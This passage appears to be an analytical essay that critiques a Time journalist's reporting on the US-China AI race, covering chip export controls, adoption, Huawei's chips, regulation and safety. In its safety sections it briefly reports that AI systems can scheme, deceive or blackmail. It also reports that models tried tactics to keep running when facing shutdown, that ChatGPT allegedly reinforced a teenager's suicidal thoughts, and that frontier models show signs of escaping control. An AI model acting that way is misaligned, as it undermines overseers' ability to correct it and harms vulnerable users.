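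In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had no current plans to resume. About 600,000 of them were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. The cover story had reported Trump's claim that Xi "responded positively" to his decision, and rightly did not present it as fact.

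Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, and that licensed sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei says the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

The size of the Hong Kong stockpile illustrates the opponents' concern, since it holds almost 300 times as many chips as the 2,048 weaker ones on which DeepSeek trained V3. If the controls work mainly by limiting how many chips China has, as Lennart Heim of RAND argued, sales on that scale would undo much of their effect. The cover story mentions this side of the argument only as "worries in some quarters" and names no one who holds it. Campbell's TSMC feature and "The Shift East" have the same gap, though he shares responsibility for the cover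 story with two co-authors.

Events since then have weakened the addiction theory more than the case against it. The theory depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, and it mostly didn't. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips had already taken over the home market by August 2026, when the first limited deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products, so Lutnick may have been right about the developers, but he hadn't accounted for the Communist Party restricting what they could buy.

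The cover story doesn't mention smuggling, which became the bigger scandal. In December 2026, senators from both parties questioned Huang about advanced Nvidia chips reaching China illegally (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A month earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A licence to sell an older chip does little to control China's computing power if companies can smuggle newer ones or rent them abroad.

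### How the story treats safety

Near the start, the writers claim that in 2025 the debate over using AI responsibly "gave way to a sprint to deploy it as fast as possible." Soon afterwards they report that AI systems can "scheme, deceive, or blackmail" and may eventually outcompete humans. They describe no experiment and name no laboratory, so a newcomer couldn't tell whether the blackmail had happened in a test or to a customer.

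Chow said on WNYC that researchers inside the labs had found that models would try various tactics to stay running if they thought people were about to shut them down. He also said that most labs other than Anthropic had "cast AI safety to the wayside." That charge is Chow's rather than Campbell's, and it is stronger than anything in the cover story on the subject.

The story covers harm to chatbot users much more thoroughly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents say the chatbot reinforced them. He died by suicide in April 2025, and in August they sued OpenAI, citing chat logs that appear to show ChatGPT advising him on methods. OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product. The writers link the case to a known fault, the model's tendency to flatter users and agree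 with their delusions, and they get OpenAI's Nick Turley to admit that the company had been optimising for the wrong signals.

The cover story overstates an OpenAI estimate about users' mental health. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The story describes this as half a million people "regularly exhibiting mania or psychosis," which drops the word "possible" and treats a weekly count as a lasting condition.

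The cover story quotes Hassabis on the largest risk, which he said nobody yet knows enough to quantify. He added that more advanced systems might prove easier to control than expected, but he still saw significant risk. The story reports that warnings of extinction have "mostly quieted," that the "doomers" have been marginalised and that AI's leaders now use them as a punch line. Elsewhere in the issue, according to Deseret News, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned that society isn't ready.

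Almost all of this material comes from the United States, including the grieving parents, the lawsuits, the polls and the politicians who want safeguards. The passages on China cover products, chips, factories and state plans. Their one sentence on Chinese regulation describes it as a way to speed up development "in the shape it wants." He Xiaopeng, who runs the carmaker XPeng, comes closest to discussing safety when he predicts that people will find work controlling and managing robots, but he is talking about jobs. Readers could easily conclude that China has no safety debate, though the story contains no evidence for that.

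### Whether the cautious had lost

The writers conclude that "the risk-averse are no longer in the driver's seat." In December 2025 this was a fair description of Washington, at least. But several polls they cite had found that Americans would prefer safe development even if it meant going slower.

The description was out of date within eight months. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Half of the people on Time's cover later endorsed a slowdown. Amodei called for one in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

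In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that companies shape for their own benefit.

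So the people who build AI began to take caution seriously again before the White House did. China remains part of the argument because an American company that slows down has to worry about being overtaken. Amodei's opposition to chip sales to China fits with his call for a slowdown, because American labs can take more time if China is further behind.

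## Adoption, chips and regulation: his reporting in 2026

Seven weeks after the cover story, Campbell moved from Washington's view of the race to China's in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*. He argues that American policymakers are chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, while China is "more focused on diffusing AI across society." Perrigo contributed reporting from Silicon Valley, but Campbell has the only byline, so the article is the clearest statement of Campbell's view of the race.

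Campbell writes that "real-world adoption may determine the race for AI dominance," and compares this with how the United States overtook Britain and Germany after an earlier industrial revolution. The idea is that a technology with many uses makes a country richer only once factories, hospitals and offices have changed how they work, so a country that invents it first can gain less than one that uses it more widely.

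### The evidence for China's approach

Campbell's main source is Robin Li of Baidu, who told him, "I don't think about AGI a lot." Li said Baidu trains its models to solve problems in its own applications and that nobody should try to build one super-smart system for everyone. In a separate interview that year, Li told Campbell that applications matter more than chips or models. Li has a commercial reason to think so, since Baidu's business depends on applications such as robotaxis and digital humans.

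Yan Junjie, who runs the start-up MiniMax, told Campbell that the company aims to offer services comparable to OpenAI's at about a tenth of the cost, and that many people in South and Southeast Asia would balk at paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. Low prices also appeal to some American companies. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that he was dropping ChatGPT for Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap."

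Campbell says the state's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to integrate AI into 90% of China's economy by 2030, which is a loose summary. The plan's 90% target is for how widely people and organisations use smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, and a company could meet it without becoming more productive. Campbell calls the plan's language grandiose and links to a Carnegie Endowment article that, judging by its web address, argues the plan won't work, but he doesn't report the argument.

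Local governments also compete to attract companies, as they did with electric cars. The robot maker AgiBot pays no tax or rent on its premises in Shanghai. It shipped 1,000 robots in 2024 and aimed for 10,000 in 2026. AGIBOT (2026) announced in June that it had built its 15,000th robot, so the target looks realistic.

But production figures don't measure how useful the robots are. Wang Xingxing, who runs AgiBot's rival Unitree, said in August 2026 that humanoid robots might still be years from a "ChatGPT moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*). Unitree had just gone public and its shares had risen 460%, so he had good reason to sound more optimistic.

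### Whether China is ahead on adoption

Campbell reports that China has more than 5,300 AI companies, a $160 billion to $170 billion AI industry, and six times as many generative AI patents as the United States. None of these figures measures adoption. The article doesn't include the comparison the thesis needs, of how many Chinese and American businesses use AI and what they gain from it.

Campbell comes closest to a comparison in his passage on robotaxis. Baidu's Apollo Go had completed more than 17 million rides, the most in the world, and its 250,000 rides a week matched Waymo's, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each company had about 1,000 cars in one major city. Waymo had around a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing market, while Apollo Go had 1% of Wuhan's. Campbell takes the 1% as a sign that Apollo Go has a lot of room to grow. He may be right, but the gap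 in market share also means that robotaxis had spread much further in San Francisco than in Wuhan.

Campbell also quotes Jeffrey Ding, a specialist who doubts that China has the advantage. Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about how diffusion shapes economic competition, distinguished between doing well on isolated tests and making businesses more productive. He told Campbell that the United States is "very well positioned, but it's going to be a diffusion marathon." Campbell concedes that the United States has so far been much better than China at spreading general-purpose technologies, a process that usually takes decades. He gives Ding's reading of the evidence only one paragraph, though it should count for a lot because Campbell's thesis closely resembles Ding's theory.

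Later evidence is mixed. Campbell (2026), in a profile of ByteDance's chief executive, reported that the company's assistant Doubao reached 345 million monthly users in March 2026. That is about a quarter of China's population, but using an assistant once a month is weak adoption. In another profile, Campbell (2026) reported that Alibaba hoped to reach $4.4 billion in annualised AI revenue by the end of 2026, a modest target for a company that has pledged at least $53 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure. Alibaba had also begun charging large commercial users who resell access to its newest flagship model, so Chinese models may not stay as cheap as they were when Airbnb chose Qwen.

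The evidence on exports supports Campbell more strongly. According to Semafor's *China's 'physical AI' takes center stage* (2026), experts saw a new "China shock" coming from advanced technology, and Beijing was looking to robots, AI and pharmaceuticals for export growth. China's three leading robotaxi companies were already operating in the United Arab Emirates when Campbell wrote his article.

Campbell leaves out the downsides of fast adoption. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) describes how AI is starting to reshape the job market, with support from state policies that some economists think could weaken the economy. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) follows young people in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, who meet in a living room to teach themselves AI while unemployment for their generation is at 18.9%. They first learn how to get around OpenAI's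 block on users in China so they can use its coding tool.

American developers also build on Chinese models. The San Francisco company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, has acknowledged basing a top product on a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI, according to Fortune (2026). A product from one country can therefore depend on a model from the other, which makes adoption hard to use as a measure of which country is ahead.

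### Chinese developers who want AGI

The article's last major interview weakens its contrast between the two countries. Zhu Song-chun left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 and leads BigAI, a state-sponsored institute where, in Campbell's words, 300 researchers are "fixated on realizing AGI." Zhu thinks language models learn patterns without understanding causes. He is instead building TongTong, a character in a virtual city who has her own drives and is supposed to learn why people make the choices they do. Zhu claims she reasons as well as a six-year-old. Campbell presents this as a claim but gives no test result or outside opinion.

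Campbell reconciles Zhu with the thesis by noting that Zhu expects AGI to arrive gradually, through work with hospitals and factories, rather than in one sudden breakthrough. But this shows only that Zhu prefers a different route to AGI.

Seven months later, Campbell himself reported a stronger counterexample in his profile of Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive. Campbell (2026) quotes Yang as saying, "Of course I want to do AGI," and calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Campbell's January article presents Moonshot and five other start-ups as part of China's AI boom.

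Other writers have also moved away from a simple division. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists after noticing that AI experts had long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled," or convinced that AGI is coming and matters most. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers pursue goals other than AGI because of constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's policy. If a chip shortage is part of the reason, some developers might pursue AGI harder once they could buy more chips. Campbell comes close to this point when he writes that China will have to rely on cheap, widely used products until it closes its gap in AI chips.

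The contrast also suited Beijing. After the December cover story, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) used Li, MiniMax and AgiBot to contrast China's practical approach with a Western race for AGI that it said could become an "AI black hole." The contrast may still be accurate, but state media's approval is a reason to check it against what Chinese developers say they want.

### The AI Tigers and the gap in models

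Campbell writes that DeepSeek's success set off a rush of investment, "spotlighted by the rise of six AI unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) that became known as the AI Tigers: StepFun, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and Baichuan. DeepSeek may well have brought the Tigers more money and attention, but it can't have caused the rise of at least one of them, Baichuan. In a 2024 profile of its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, Campbell had already put the company's value at $2.7 billion. Time chose Wang for that year's list of influential people in AI, months before R1 came out, as Feng reported in *Time's AI list names China's cyberspace chief, ByteDance CEO among most influential*.

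Whether China has "caught up," as the headline puts it, depends on which models one compares. Moonshot claimed in 2026 that its Kimi K3 could rival leading American models on certain tests. By December the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they trailed the strongest public American models by some months. Anthropic and OpenAI also held far more powerful models they hadn't released, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026), so the full gap was wider than public comparisons suggest.

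The US government says Chinese companies got this close through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six of the companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Anthropic told Fortune that the method can be legitimate, but objected to competitors using it to acquire powerful capabilities quickly and cheaply.

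Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026).

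The accusation bears on a passage where Campbell treats China's "resourceful harvesting of American IP" as largely past and describes a new generation of self-taught founders. If distillation contributed a lot, China's dependence on American IP has continued in a new form. His argument about adoption would be less affected, because a cheap model can spread however its developer trained it. But China would struggle to overtake the United States in models if it relied on distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from.

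### Three comparisons of Huawei's chips

Within eight months, Campbell's articles compared Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's in three ways.

| Article | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "The Shift East," June 2025 | The Ascend 910C reaches up to 60% of an H100's performance | Speed at running a finished model |
| Person of the Year, December 2025 | Huawei's chips outperform the best Nvidia chips legal in China | Rank against products that US rules had limited |
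| "How China Caught Up," January 2026 | The 910C has about 76% of an H200's processing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth | Technical specifications |

The 60% and 76% figures describe the same Huawei chip, so they don't show that Huawei caught up with a better Nvidia chip. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and the two have the same peak processing power. The figures differ because the 60% comes from tests by DeepSeek, according to TechRepublic's *$128 Billion Huawei AI Bet That's Shaking Silicon Valley*, while the 76% reflects peak processing power.

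Chips rarely reach their peak performance because they often wait for data from memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which that data arrives. Software also matters, and Huawei's is newer and less stable than Nvidia's, according to ChoZan's *Huawei AI Chips*.

The relevant Nvidia chip for the December comparison was the H20, a weakened model made for China. ChoZan reports that the 910C has more processing power than the H20 but only about 80% of its memory bandwidth, so "outperform" is accurate only for processing power. Once Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, the claim no longer held on either measure.

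All three comparisons also leave out quantity. Council on Foreign Relations researchers calculated that if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, their total computing power would still be only about 5% of Nvidia's. Huawei shipped more than 812,000 that year, according to Tom's Hardware, so the assumed volume was about right. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, with high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. The council uses its figures to argue against selling H200s to China, a case Campbell again leaves out.

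He reports, citing Reuters, that Beijing was blocking H200 imports, "presumably to boost demand for homegrown equivalents." This is a better explanation than the one in the cover story, which blamed Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction. Beijing also helps its chipmakers by letting companies deduct $1.2 million from taxable income for every $1 million they spend on chip research, and a draft plan could raise that deduction to $2 million. Li of Baidu said he wasn't very worried about the restrictions, but added that he would very much like Nvidia's most advanced chips.

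### He Tingbo and the Tau Scaling Law

Campbell wrote about Huawei again in August 2026, in a short profile of He Tingbo, who has led its chip development since 2003. TIME's *He Tingbo* (2026) begins with her letter to staff in 2019, when Washington started cutting the company off. In it, she announced that Huawei would start using the backup chips her team had quietly spent years building.

For decades the industry followed Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Huawei can't easily keep up, because the controls deny it the best tools for making transistors smaller. In May 2026 He unveiled an alternative, the Tau Scaling Law, based on gaining speed through better design throughout the hardware, including how chips connect and work together. Unlike Moore's Law, which described decades of actual progress, it is so far a company's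 plan. Campbell explains the idea in one sentence and gives no results.

Huawei is already trying to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Campbell reports plans for a unit of 8,192 Ascend processors and a cluster of more than 520,000. Epoch AI estimates that the new Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an H100, so the cluster would match about 260,000 H100s at best. In practice it would match fewer, because linked chips spend time exchanging data. That would be a very large machine, but it would need a great deal of electricity and many of the memory chips that Huawei struggles to obtain.

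### Permission and prohibition

The January article presents regulation as another area where China is seeking an advantage. In Campbell's account, American companies may do anything the law doesn't ban, while Chinese companies may do only what the government explicitly permits. He thinks the American approach looks better for business but leads to "lawsuits and bickering" when a product reaches the real world.

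His main examples, which he had already used in "The Shift East," are the robotaxi businesses that Uber, Ford and General Motors gave up or paused. These examples fit the argument badly. Collisions rather than lawsuits set back Uber and General Motors. General Motors also needed licences, which California suspended, so it wasn't free to do whatever the law didn't ban. Waymo kept expanding under the same American rules.

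The flying car is a clearer case of government permission helping a company. XPeng planned to sell a six-wheeled vehicle carrying a two-seat aircraft for about $280,000, starting in the third quarter of 2026. Officials had to write rules on the number of wheels, charging and a new kind of pilot's licence. XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, told Campbell that he couldn't deliver the product without those rules and that meetings across several ministries had been very effective. But aircraft also need official approval to carry passengers in the United States, so this example shows little about how the two systems differ.

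Both examples are products that Beijing wants. A permission-based system can move quickly in such cases because ministries write the rules together, but it can also stop a product that officials dislike. Chatbots would have illustrated both sides. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values," and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with visible notices and data hidden in the file.

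Campbell mentions none of this, nor the censorship that the 2023 rules require. He does return to the subject of his 2019 feature, reporting that the United States has sanctioned four companies founded by former Microsoft researchers for their roles in the surveillance and repression of Muslims in China. But the sanctions appear in a passage about where Chinese talent comes from, and he doesn't connect them to his praise for the regulatory system.

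### Chinese AI safety, under other bylines

The January article also leaves out China's work on the risks of advanced AI. TC260, a national standards committee, had published an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and updated it in 2025. The framework covers the risk of people losing control of AI. In March 2026, too late for the article, the committee set up a working group on the most advanced systems. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks the United States and China could share testing methods and incident reports without adopting the same laws, according to TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026).

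Chris Stokel-Walker wrote that profile for Time's 2026 list of influential people in AI. Campbell wrote at least seven entries for the same list, five of them on people at Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and AgiBot. His entries on the leaders of the first four companies cover models, chips, users and revenue, but not safety. His entries for *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* include profiles of the heads of Huawei, TSMC and the robotaxi company Pony.ai. Editors may have assigned all of these subjects, so they are weak evidence of his interests. None of his known articles from 2025 or 2026 is about Chinese AI safety.

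Beyond Campbell's reporting, Time published an opinion piece in September 2026, *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026), which argued that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but had plenty to discuss. That month the Otago Daily Times (2026) published *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026).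 The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

Campbell couldn't have included these warnings in January, but they weaken a common American argument, which Thompson describes, that the United States can't slow down because China won't. An essay in a party journal shows that loss of control had become a subject for the party's own publications, which a reader who knew China only through Campbell's articles on its companies wouldn't expect. The essay doesn't prove that China would accept limits.

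Campbell (2026) also wrote about human control of machines in *March of the Machines*, which examines the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot that the San Francisco company Foundation is developing for war and testing in Ukraine. "The question is how much autonomy is too much," he writes in the version republished by The Independent (Uganda) (2026). The article presents China, alongside Russia, as a rival developing the same technology in what Foundation's chief executive calls an arms race that is "already happening."
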